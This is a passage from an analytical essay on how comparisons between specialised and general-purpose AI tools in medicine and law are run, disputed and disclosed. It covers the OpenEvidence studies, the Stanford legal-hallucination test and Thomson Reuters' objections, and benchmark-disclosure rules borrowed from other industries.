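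Changes in the general-purpose models probably don't explain the disagreement. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which outperformed OpenEvidence in one and did worse than it in the other. The GPT and Claude models were newer in the study where OpenEvidence outperformed them.

OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, or the way the NYU group accessed it may have made it look worse. Feng and colleagues say they used the programming interface because copying from the website can spoil the formatting or cut an answer short. The NYU physicians complained that OpenEvidence's answers were disorganised and incomplete, as one would expect from bad copying. In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence led on completeness by 30.9 points. Nobody has shown that copying caused the NYU complaints, but it would be worth checking because the two studies conflict most directly on completeness.

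The questions probably also mattered, since each group took its real queries from users of one side's product. Doctors may choose different tools for different questions. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as drug doses, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do this, each product collects the kind of question it answers best. A company can also adapt its product to the questions its users ask, and Feng and colleagues say OpenEvidence did so.

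The HealthBench questions came from neither group of users, so they provide a partial check on whether the source of the questions explains the disagreement. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 10.6 points smaller on them, as we'd expect if its users' questions favoured it. But the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −2 to 23, so it could be due to chance. OpenEvidence also lost clearly on HealthBench in the NYU study and won on it in the other study, so the source of the questions can't be the whole explanation.

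The scoring method could also have reversed the HealthBench result. The NYU group had AI judges mark answers against OpenAI's lists of criteria, while Feng and colleagues asked physicians which of two answers they preferred. Using AI judges doesn't seem to explain the reversal on its own. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons on the OpenEvidence users' questions, the models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, though they disagreed with the physicians about the order of the rest. The fixed criteria may have mattered more, for example by rewarding points that the physicians didn't think worth including.

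On the real queries, the two studies rated different dimensions, which favoured different products. The NYU physicians rated clarity, which was OpenEvidence's worst dimension. Feng and colleagues left out clarity but included source quality and verifiability, which should suit a tool built around the medical literature. This can explain some of the disagreement about which product is better overall, but not OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy.

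The two studies can't separate these explanations any further, because OpenEvidence's version and the method of access changed together from one study to the other, as did the raters, the scale and the dimensions. Somebody could rescore Feng and colleagues' public answers on the NYU scale to see how much the scoring matters, but outsiders can't rescore the NYU answers on Feng and colleagues' scale without the NYU queries.

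A third study gives some support to the explanation that the two studies disagreed because they used different kinds of question. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on Chinese-language material. OpenEvidence came seventh on standard clinical scenarios, which state the question and supply the facts needed to answer it, but first on real laboratory reports, where the system had to work out what the clinical problem was. However, the scoring criteria also differed between the two tasks, and with only ten systems the relation between the two rankings is very uncertain.

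Zhao and colleagues used OpenEvidence through its website, so testing it that way doesn't always prevent it from winning. They also cite a published reply that questions the NYU study's conclusion because its benchmarks were limited in scope.

### Specialisation and the strength of the base model

Neither study shows whether specialising a model for medicine makes it better. A specialised tool usually runs on a general-purpose model, its base model, and OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't disclose which ones they use. The difference in scores has two parts:

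tool's lead = gain from specialisation + (strength of the tool's base model − strength of the rival model)

Suppose a company builds a tool by specialising a base model, which raises the model's score from 60 to 65. If a rival general-purpose model scores 70, the tool loses by 5 points, although specialisation helped. If the base model had instead scored 72 and specialisation had lowered that to 71, the tool would beat the same rival by a point.

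*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared Doctorina, a clinical product whose main components ran on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, with newer models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Customers can learn from this comparison which product did better, but it is a poor test of specialisation because Doctorina's base models were older.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes a cleaner comparison as part of a test of 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. It compares medical models with the general-purpose models that developers built them from. The scores below are average win rates against other models on tasks with checkable answers.

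| General-purpose base model | Medical version | Base model's score | Medical version's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The two MedGemma models are the best evidence that medical training helps. Baichuan-M2's gain is harder to interpret because Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and its base model is not. AntAngelMed's gain is doubtful because the same paper elsewhere gives the two scores as 0.487 and 0.489. Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its base model on these tasks but better on open-ended ones, scoring 0.568 to the base model's 0.516.

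Warner and colleagues also found that medical models were more likely to fail to follow formatting instructions and give correct answers in an unexpected form. They wrote a lenient grading program to allow for this. A stricter one would have made specialisation look less useful than it is.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict these results. It tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities and concluded that general-purpose models consistently outperform medical ones. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, while the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6%. But the models differed in size and developer, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of medical training. "Consistently" is also too strong, because Baichuan-M3 beat Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%. GPT-4.1 was again the grader, so the objection to an OpenAI judge also applies to OpenAI's lead in this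 study.

The best general-purpose models also beat every medical model in *Medmarks*, so the two studies don't really contradict each other. Medical training can improve a model without making it as good as a much stronger one.

*LiveMedBench* also adds new cases every week to limit contamination. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases published after their training data ended. Yan and colleagues attribute this to contamination and outdated knowledge, though the newer cases may also have been harder.

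Further training is only one way to specialise a model, and probably not the most important one for OpenEvidence and UpToDate. Vishwanath and colleagues say that both rely heavily on retrieval, which means looking up relevant documents before answering. Yan and colleagues tested the effect of retrieval on six models by having each answer the cases from January 2026 with and without it:

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
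|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.7% | 15.5% |

Every model improved with retrieval, but the strongest improved least and the weakest most. The test covered only one retrieval system and one set of cases, and OpenEvidence's own system may be much better. Still, retrieval left a large gap between the weak models and GPT-5.2. A specialised tool with a weak base model could gain a lot from its medical library and still do worse than a good general-purpose model.

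## Is "we did not intend that use" a good answer to a bad result?

It can be, mainly when someone concludes from the result that the product is badly made. The maker can then fairly object that the test used the product for the wrong job, if the maker had told users about the limit and offered something more suitable. The objection has little bearing on what the technology can do, and even less on whether the public is at risk.

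A 2024 dispute over legal research tools is a well-documented example, although it reverses the usual roles. The maker of a specialised tool called it unsuitable, and the general-purpose model was included only for comparison.

### The Stanford test

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have long dominated legal research in the US. In late 2023 and early 2024, both launched chatbots that retrieve documents from their company's own library before answering. Both promoted retrieval as a remedy for hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce made-up information. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

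*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025; first released in May 2024) tested these claims with 202 questions. Most were general research questions or questions about the law of a particular place or time. Another 22 contained a false premise, including one that asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached somebody's solar panels.

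The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and cited sources that supported it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or cited nothing. It counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, so the term covers more than invented cases.

The first round compared LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI and OpenAI's GPT-4. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions and Ask Practical Law AI on 18%. Both hallucinated on more than 17%. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than either, but it had no documents to consult. It was also instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have encouraged it to guess.

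Ask Practical Law AI searches only Practical Law, a collection of guides, checklists and templates written by Thomson Reuters' in-house lawyers. It doesn't search court decisions or statutes. Thomson Reuters told the legal technology blog LawSites that research into primary law "is not its intended use" and that another product, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, was the right tool. Daniel Ho, the senior researcher, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to that product.

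Thomson Reuters says it gave Magesh and colleagues access to the Westlaw tool in the days before publication, after seeing an advance copy, but they say they got access after the first results were out. They began testing the tool on 23 May, the original date of Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), which announced the study. Access therefore came very close to publication on either account.

### The right product

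Stanford HAI added the new results on 30 May. The final figures were roughly these:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% |

Thomson Reuters was right that the first test used a poor product for the job. The tool it preferred was accurate more than twice as often, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often, so testing the right product still did not support the claim about hallucinations.

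Answer length explains some of this. The Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for error. If we leave out incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21% and the Westlaw tool in 44%. At Lexis+ AI's rate of error per word, a 350-word answer would contain a hallucination about

1 − 0.79^(350/219) ≈ 31%

of the time. Length could therefore account for a little under half of the gap.

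The Westlaw tool's hallucinations seem to have come more from misreading documents than from failing to find them. Magesh and colleagues found that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinations and poor retrieval to 20% (some had several causes). In one answer, the tool attributed a policy to a court when the court had only said that the defendant announced it.

Thomson Reuters then objected to the study's questions instead of its choice of product. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, wrote that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", and that the study included question types the company rarely or never saw. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reported the reply on 10 June.

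Both figures could be correct. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and say their rate doesn't estimate how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary use. But odd questions probably don't explain the whole difference, because the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions and less accurate on the kinds lawyers really ask. Dahn described the internal grading, in which two lawyers marked each answer and a senior lawyer settled disagreements, but published no questions or answers that outsiders could use to check the 90%.

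Meanwhile, LexisNexis was advertising the first result. Its article *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), dated two days after the update, claimed that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at "more than three times" the rate of the Thomson Reuters product. Its rate was about 1.5 times that of the Westlaw tool. The article conceded that a true head-to-head comparison had been difficult, but it omitted the Westlaw result and Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate.

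### Legal comparisons since then

The benchmarking company Vals AI tried to prevent this kind of dispute by testing products only with their makers' consent and only on tasks they were designed for. Its *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 research questions to ChatGPT and three specialised tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. ChatGPT and the specialised tools both scored 80% on accuracy, but the specialised tools scored 6 points higher on source quality.

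Makers could also withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing, although Thomson Reuters had taken part in an earlier Vals report on other tasks, according to LawSites (2025). The rules gave makers little reason to complain about unintended use, but the results couldn't help a buyer considering Westlaw or Lexis.

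*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Stanford study, tested those two companies' tools on a use they openly advertise, surveying the law of all fifty states. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. The best general-purpose model with ordinary retrieval had scored 66% in earlier work.

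Some of the researchers had helped to build STARA, the tool with the top score of 83%, so a replication by outsiders would be useful. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, which forced Afane and colleagues to cut the background information. But that was a limit of the product, and Thomson Reuters could hardly call surveys an unintended use of a survey tool.

General-purpose models have since become much better at research, provided they can look things up. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen of them 413 questions and counted an answer as correct only if it met every requirement and its citations checked out. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, answering 42.9% correctly when it could search the web and case law, but only 8.7% without tools. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the score on this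 benchmark had reached 55% by October. GPT-4's results without documents are therefore a poor guide to what a general-purpose product can do in legal research today.

Specialisation can still help. Thomson Reuters trained its own model, Thomson, from an open Alibaba model. The company's own report, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), reports that this raised the average score on legal tests from 73.3 to 78.4, level with Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.3. In Chinese law, *LexRubric* (2026) found that the leading general-purpose models beat most legal ones, and *ChJGBench* (2026) found that a small legal model was competitive on criminal judgments but often lost on civil and administrative ones. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), a purpose-built model won by 0.68 to 0.61, but it was compared with older general-purpose models such as GPT-4o.

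Legal work is now also an official use of general-purpose AI products. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant* that Microsoft's product followed similar offerings from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within five months. These four companies will find it hard to call a bad result in legal research an unintended use.

### Malfunctions and alternative uses

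In *Technical Functions* (2010), the philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed a theory that fits such disputes. Its central idea is the use plan, a series of actions, some involving the artefact, by which a user tries to reach a goal. The use plan for a kettle is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour, and the goal is hot water. On this view, designers design use plans as well as objects, and must communicate the plans to users.

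An artefact's function is then the capacity that makes the plan work. Slightly simplified, a person can say that a kettle has the function of boiling water if:

1. the person believes that the kettle can boil water when someone follows the plan, and that this helps the plan succeed;
2. the person can justify those beliefs;
3. the people who developed the plan chose the kettle for this capacity and communicated the plan to others.

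A kettle malfunctions if someone uses it as its designer intended, under normal conditions, and the water stays cold. If someone tries to cook soup in it and the soup burns, an alternative use has failed, but the kettle may be working properly. An alternative use can still be rational if the user has good reason to expect it to work, such as opening a paint tin with a screwdriver.

Thomson Reuters replied, in effect, that the Stanford researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a task it was not made for. This is a good defence of most of the incomplete answers. The company says it designed the product to decline questions unrelated to its library, so the product was working as planned when it declined to discuss a court decision.

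The defence is much weaker for the false answers. When asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, the tool gave reasons to do with international copyright, although she had not dissented. This example came from a trial run and isn't in the study's figures. If the designers meant the tool to decline such questions, answering them with falsehoods was a malfunction by the company's own account.

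It's harder to say what counts as an alternative use of a product sold as general. Treating ChatGPT's use plan as "ask it anything" is too strict, because nobody promised success at every task. Almost no question would be an alternative use, and every wrong answer would look like a malfunction. Saying that OpenAI supplies no particular plan and users invent their own each time is far too lenient on the maker, because a wrong answer would then never be a malfunction.

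Under a more sensible plan between these two, a user who asks a question gets either a useful answer or a clear sign that the product can't give one. A chatbot that can't read X-rays reliably should tell the user so instead of confidently misreading one. The maker of a general product can still rule out particular uses, but it has to name them and make sure the user is told. Magesh and colleagues make a related point about legal tools, which give users an open chat box that accepts any legal question.

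(Some philosophers, including Beth Preston, think that theories like this one give designers too much authority, because what people regularly do with a thing can also determine what it is for. On that view, makers have even less control over which uses count as alternative.)

### Three claims, three verdicts

The maker's intention is irrelevant to what the technology can do. Ask Practical Law AI did badly at case law partly because its library had no case law, and that would have been true even if Thomson Reuters had intended it for general research. Any of the five senses of "intended" may point to a reason for failure, such as missing training or documents, but the reason is what matters. The Stanford researchers dealt with the missing documents by switching to a tool with a suitable library. LawSites had a fair complaint about the first round, which used the Practical Law result to challenge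 the "nearly zero" remark that the executive had made about the Westlaw tool.

In judging whether a product is good, the maker's intention matters only if the maker communicated the limit and a suitable product was available. Thomson Reuters only partly met the first condition. Both its tools carried a notice that they could produce inaccuracies, but the notice didn't tell users which questions to avoid. Magesh and colleagues quote marketing that says Practical Law covers "all major practice areas" and helps lawyers "deliver accurate answers quickly and confidently". A lawyer could easily take this as an invitation to ask general legal questions. It doesn't prove that the company sold the chatbot for the tested use, because it describes the library rather than the chatbot, and practical guidance isn't the same as case law. Dahn later conceded that such products "could be more explicit about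 specific limitations".

On the second condition, law firms could buy the Westlaw tool, but the researchers had asked for it three times without success. The company could reasonably tell a law firm that chose badly to have used the other product, but that is a poor reply to people it had refused. OpenAI's reply about triage is weak on the first condition, since a patient can send ChatGPT one message and act on the first answer.

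Whether the public is at risk depends on what people actually do with the product and what they can be expected to do. A warning helps only if it changes their behaviour. The maker's intention may still affect who is to blame, but a patient who stays at home with a heart attack after consulting a model is in the same danger whether or not the terms of use forbade the question.

### Intended purpose in law

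The EU's AI Act uses both the maker's intention and foreseeable behaviour. It defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. A company that advertises a use and disclaims it in a manual therefore creates evidence against itself.

"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means using a system in a way that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks from such misuse as well as from intended use, so they can't leave out such a risk just because they didn't intend the use.

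But many general chatbots may never reach that stage, because the intended purpose also largely determines whether a system is high-risk. For example, the list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to help judges research and interpret the law, but not ordinary research tools for lawyers. If a provider credibly excludes all the listed uses, foreseeable misuse may never be assessed. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

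The definitions are already law, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including documenting the tasks the model is intended to perform.

In the US, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other purposes. Federal regulations define "intended uses" by the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent includes their statements and advertising, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it. The maker's knowledge that people use the product for something else can also count. Since 2021, however, the rules have said that a company's knowledge that health professionals use an already authorised or exempt device in a new way is not enough on its own to show that the company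 intends that use.

A maker that says its general chatbot isn't for diagnosis has a good argument that these rules don't cover it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has generally not treated such chatbots as devices. The argument weakens as the maker adds health features and promotes them. Congress also exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it serves health professionals, so the exemption doesn't cover chatbots that advise patients.

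Rules based on intended use can treat two products differently even when they give the same advice. Gary Weissman and colleagues showed in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support* (2025) that GPT-4 and Llama 3 readily gave the kind of advice the FDA regulates, even when instructed to give only exempt advice. These rules make planning easier for companies, but they can fail to cover a product that millions of people use as a doctor.

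### What users see and do

If makers want to rely on a limit, they need to tell users about it, and in medicine they increasingly don't. For *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (2025), Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou gave successive models from several companies 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. They checked whether the output included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model can't give medical advice. The share of answers to the health questions that included one fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025.

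This doesn't prove that users are worse off. Many people skip standard warnings, newer models are more accurate, and a clear instruction to call an ambulance is more useful than a disclaimer. The count also leaves out notices elsewhere on the screen. But if a company's chatbot answers a medical question without any caveat, a sentence in the company's usage policy is a weak defense.

Makers also cannot call the use unforeseeable. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Some of them were surely asking about recipes or exercise, but if only a tenth asked about medical problems, that would still be more than 23 million people.

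Legal use also seems common. In November 2026, Stanford HAI reported research by Ho that found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection. These signs don't prove AI use or identify the product. Afane and colleagues mention over four hundred court cases worldwide with citations or statutes made up by AI, apparently mostly by consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. That may be partly because more people use consumer chatbots.

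A refusal is harder to overlook than a disclaimer, but tests can penalize it. LexisNexis' "more than three times" figure depended heavily on the questions that Ask Practical Law AI had declined. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, Lexis+ AI was still accurate roughly 1.6 times as often, at about 79% compared with about half for Ask Practical Law AI. A company that sees its refusals advertised as failures has a reason to make its next product answer everything.

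## What should a published comparison disclose, and who may reply?

A published comparison should disclose which products, versions, settings and questions produced the result. The makers should have a chance to point out mistakes and reply in public, but they shouldn't be able to stop publication. Several industries have long had rules for this, and most of those rules would work for AI tests with some changes.

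### Fair use of computer benchmarks

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) is an industry body that sets standard tests for database systems. Its *Policies v6.20* requires a claim about a result to be truthful and to carry an "as of" date and a link to the result. Someone who knows the subject but isn't an expert must also be able to check the claim from public information. Thomson Reuters' claim of about 90% accuracy in internal tests would fail this rule.

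TPC also bars comparisons from using a result more than 120 days after it was withdrawn. A similar rule for AI would stop people from citing the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles that Apple's researchers later dropped from their paper.

Anyone who runs a modified version of a TPC test has to write "Derived from" before the test's name and state that the scores aren't comparable with official ones. BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports that in January 2021 TPC accused the chip maker Nvidia of comparing its scores on derived tests with official results. Testers could label modified AI benchmarks the same way, for instance when they replace the judges that score HealthBench, as the NYU group did.

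TPC (2019), a short summary, adds that anyone comparing two products on a derived test must disclose differences in processors, memory and storage. For an AI model, the equivalents are the harness, tools, reasoning effort and budget.

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which sets tests for processors and servers, last updated its rules in May 2026. A company may compare only results that follow the rules of the same benchmark and major version, and it must state the basis of the comparison. A claim to the best score "among industry-leading servers" breaks this rule because nobody can tell which servers count. Researchers may publish results that don't follow a benchmark's rules, but they must mark them clearly, for example with "(nc)" for non-compliant.

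Tables, diagrams and abstracts must also make this clear on their own, because people often copy them out of papers. An AI version of this rule would have required "four vignettes, two illnesses" beside the Mount Sinai figure of 52% wherever it appeared.

SPEC requires a company to disclose the basis of a comparison but doesn't judge whether the comparison is worth making. In one of its examples, a company may claim the best score among systems with Art Deco paint if it states that restriction. By the same logic, a match between ChatGPT and an Atari is fine if the headline names both products and the conditions of the match.

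MLPerf is a family of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a company may compare two results only if they come from the same benchmark and scenario, in compatible versions. It must print "unverified" next to any score that MLCommons hasn't reviewed, and state differences such as the number of chips. MLPerf has a Closed division with strict rules and an Open division with looser ones. A company that compares results across the two must list every way the Open result would break the Closed rules. Comparisons across ARC Prize's two harnesses should disclose the differences just as fully.

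These rules have three weaknesses as models for AI testing:

- The bodies rely on their trademarks and on membership. TPC can fine a member up to $10,000, but it can only ask a newspaper to follow the rules. Nobody owns a trademark on "we tested ChatGPT".
- Only members and official test partners can submit results to MLCommons for review. The word "unverified" therefore covers both a company's marketing and a careful university study.
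- Companies usually submit results for their own products, so someone who wants a high score has done the tuning. TPC treats it as a special case when the publisher of a result doesn't benefit from getting the best possible score. Most independent AI testers are in that position.

### When the comparison is an advertisement

The law adds conditions when a company uses a comparison to sell something. In the European Union, Article 4 of *Directive 2006/114/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) permits comparative advertising only if the products meet the same needs or are "intended for the same purpose". The advertisement must also compare material, relevant, verifiable and representative features, and it must not mislead people or denigrate a competitor.

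The word "or" matters for repurposed uses. Suppose the maker of a legal tool advertises that it finds case law better than a general chatbot does. The chatbot's maker probably can't defeat the comparison just by saying it never intended the chatbot for lawyers, because lawyers may use both products for the same need. Out-Law News reports that Leclerc, in a dispute with Lidl over supermarket price advertisements, argued that a company may compare different products if they are "sufficiently interchangeable". If courts apply that idea to AI, the advertiser may have to show that people use the chatbot instead of the legal tool.

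An advertiser may find it harder to show that the features are verifiable and representative. Courts can require it to produce evidence for its factual claims and treat them as inaccurate if it doesn't. A perfect score on one public exam may be easy to verify but still be weak evidence of how a product performs in ordinary use.

None of this binds independent researchers. The directive defines advertising as a representation made in the course of a trade, business, craft or profession to promote goods or services. Advertising is comparative only if it identifies a competitor or a competitor's products. A university group that tests two companies' chatbots is normally promoting neither. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the limits don't apply to an online comparison service that doesn't compete with the businesses it compares (RPC, *CJEU rules on comparative advertising and online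 comparison services*, 2025).

But a company that quotes the university's result in an advertisement has to meet the conditions itself. A paper by a company's own researchers is less clear-cut, because it may also promote the company's product.

### Notice and reply in antivirus testing

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include antivirus makers and the laboratories that test their products, has a detailed procedure for involving makers. Under AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), it goes roughly like this:

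1. The tester writes a plan covering the purpose, products, settings, method and scoring, and notifies the makers at least five business days before the test. (Fridays don't count.)
2. A maker can ask to be left out. The tester doesn't have to agree unless the plan offered that option.
3. A maker can become a "participant" at no extra charge. It then has to disclose any conflict of interest, any feature that interferes with accurate testing, and any important difference between the tested product and the one customers get. In return, it can check how the tester configured its product.
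4. If something looks badly wrong, such as a detection rate that falls from 90% to zero in a month, the tester has to try to contact the maker instead of just calling the product defective.
5. The tester publishes the versions, dates, method, funding and conflicts of interest. It also states how it obtained the products and what other services it sells to makers.
6. Participants can comment on the results on AMTSO's website, and the tester can respond once to each comment.

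(These are the rules of version 1.2. Testers were using version 1.3 by 2022, as Lajsz (2022), in *MRG Effitas Test Plan for Q2 2022 360 Degree Assessment and Certification*, stated.)

In an AI test, the third step would require a maker to disclose that it had trained its model on the test questions, or that the tester's account used a different model from the one the public gets. The standard also forbids makers to change a product to influence a test in progress. That would be hard to enforce with a chatbot, since the company can replace the model behind a website without telling anyone. A tester can at least repeat some questions at the end of the test and see whether the answers have changed.

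The procedure can work without every maker's cooperation. According to AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), the laboratory gave notice on 20 May and began testing on 26 May. Two makers became participants, and the test also covered six that did not. AMTSO's work is also extending to AI. Its *Documents* lists guidelines, adopted in September 2026, for testing agentic security products.

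AI testers shouldn't, however, copy AMTSO's practice of letting laboratories reserve previews of the results, and the chance to dispute them, for paying clients. If only some makers can correct errors that hurt their score, the results will tend to favour those makers. AMTSO requires laboratories to disclose such differences in treatment, but giving every maker the same chance would be better.

### A test that went wrong

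Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) describes a case that supports both the makers and the testers. The security company CrowdStrike hired the testing firm NSS Labs in 2016 to test its Falcon product privately, then ended the arrangement because it doubted the quality of the tests. NSS got the software through a reseller and kept testing. In February 2017, CrowdStrike asked a court to block the report, but the court refused, and NSS published a poor rating.

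NSS retracted the rating and apologised in 2019 as part of a settlement. It said the test was incomplete and that it hadn't properly configured the product with its prevention features on. A statement in a settlement is weaker evidence than an independent retest, but if it's accurate, CrowdStrike had a legitimate complaint. AMTSO's configuration check could have caught the mistake without giving CrowdStrike a veto.

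In 2018 NSS sued AMTSO and the antivirus makers CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, alleging that they boycotted testers who didn't follow AMTSO's standard. It also accused the makers of using licence agreements to restrict comparative tests, according to The Global Legal Post's *Cybersecurity firms in antitrust spat over product testing practices*. Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* notes that makers outnumber testers in AMTSO.

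A judge dismissed the antitrust claims in August 2019, partly because NSS hadn't shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market. According to TechTarget, NSS could have amended its complaint but dropped the case. The ruling therefore doesn't show that a standard is fair to testers when makers hold most of the votes. An AI testing body would be more credible if testers and users together could outvote the makers.

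### Contracts that forbid publication

In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues tested several databases and published the results, as eWEEK recounts. Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then added a licence term that banned publishing benchmarks of its database, according to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021). Such terms are now called DeWitt clauses. Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* quotes a similar one from the licence for Microsoft's SQL Server, which requires users to get written approval before disclosing a benchmark result to anyone else.

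If a company approves only the results it likes, readers will see a biased sample even if every published test is honest.

Some companies have found a compromise. By 2020, Amazon's cloud terms let Amazon publish benchmarks of a tester's products whatever the tester's terms said, according to Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020). The database company PlanetScale has replaced its DeWitt clause with a clause that allows publication if the tester discloses everything needed to repeat the test and agrees to be tested in return. Dicken, in *Transparency in benchmarking*, invites other companies to copy the wording.

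PlanetScale's clause would be a good starting point for AI products. A university loses nothing by accepting tests in return, since it usually has no competing product. But the permission to publish excludes beta features, so an AI company could prevent publication of tests of a new product for months by calling it a beta. The clause also requires a "fair" method but doesn't specify who decides what is fair.

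AI companies' terms can restrict testing without mentioning benchmarks. OpenAI's consumer terms have barred users from automatically extracting output and from using it to develop competing models. A researcher who uses a script to send 960 messages through a website may break the first rule, and a hospital that tests chatbots while building its own may worry about the second. A company can also refuse access, as the Stanford researchers found.

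### How withdrawal changes the average

Makers can also influence published results by choosing whether to take part. For its first legal report, in February 2025, Vals AI let companies choose which of seven tasks their products would attempt. Harvey, a legal AI company, chose six, and LexisNexis withdrew its product before publication. Vals AI also let makers withdraw from its later report on legal research.

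Letting makers choose tasks is partly reasonable, because a contract-review tool may have no way to do legal research. Letting them withdraw after testing is much harder to defend. Suppose five legal tools score 82, 78, 74, 62 and 54, and lawyers without AI score 72. The tools average 70, slightly worse than the lawyers. If the two weakest tools withdraw, the published average rises to 78, and the report seems to show that legal AI beats lawyers.

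The average would be too high even if all the tools were equally good. Suppose every tool would score 70 in the long run, luck moves each score with a standard deviation of 5 points, and every maker with a score below 70 withdraws. If the luck follows a normal distribution, the remaining scores will average about

70 + 5 × √(2/π) ≈ 74

The tester should at least publish the number of withdrawals. In the first example, a reader who knew that two tools had withdrawn, and assumed that neither had beaten the lowest published score, could work out that the average for all five tools was at most (82 + 78 + 74 + 74 + 74)/5 = 76.4. Making companies commit before they see any scores would be better, although those that expect to do badly could still decline to take part.

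### Should the law protect testers?

Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies should promise not to sue researchers who test their products in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. The paper is mainly about safety testing, but much of its argument applies to product comparisons. Terms aimed at abusers also deter researchers, who can't know in advance whether a company will enforce them. A company that grants exceptions one at a time can favour researchers it expects to be friendly.

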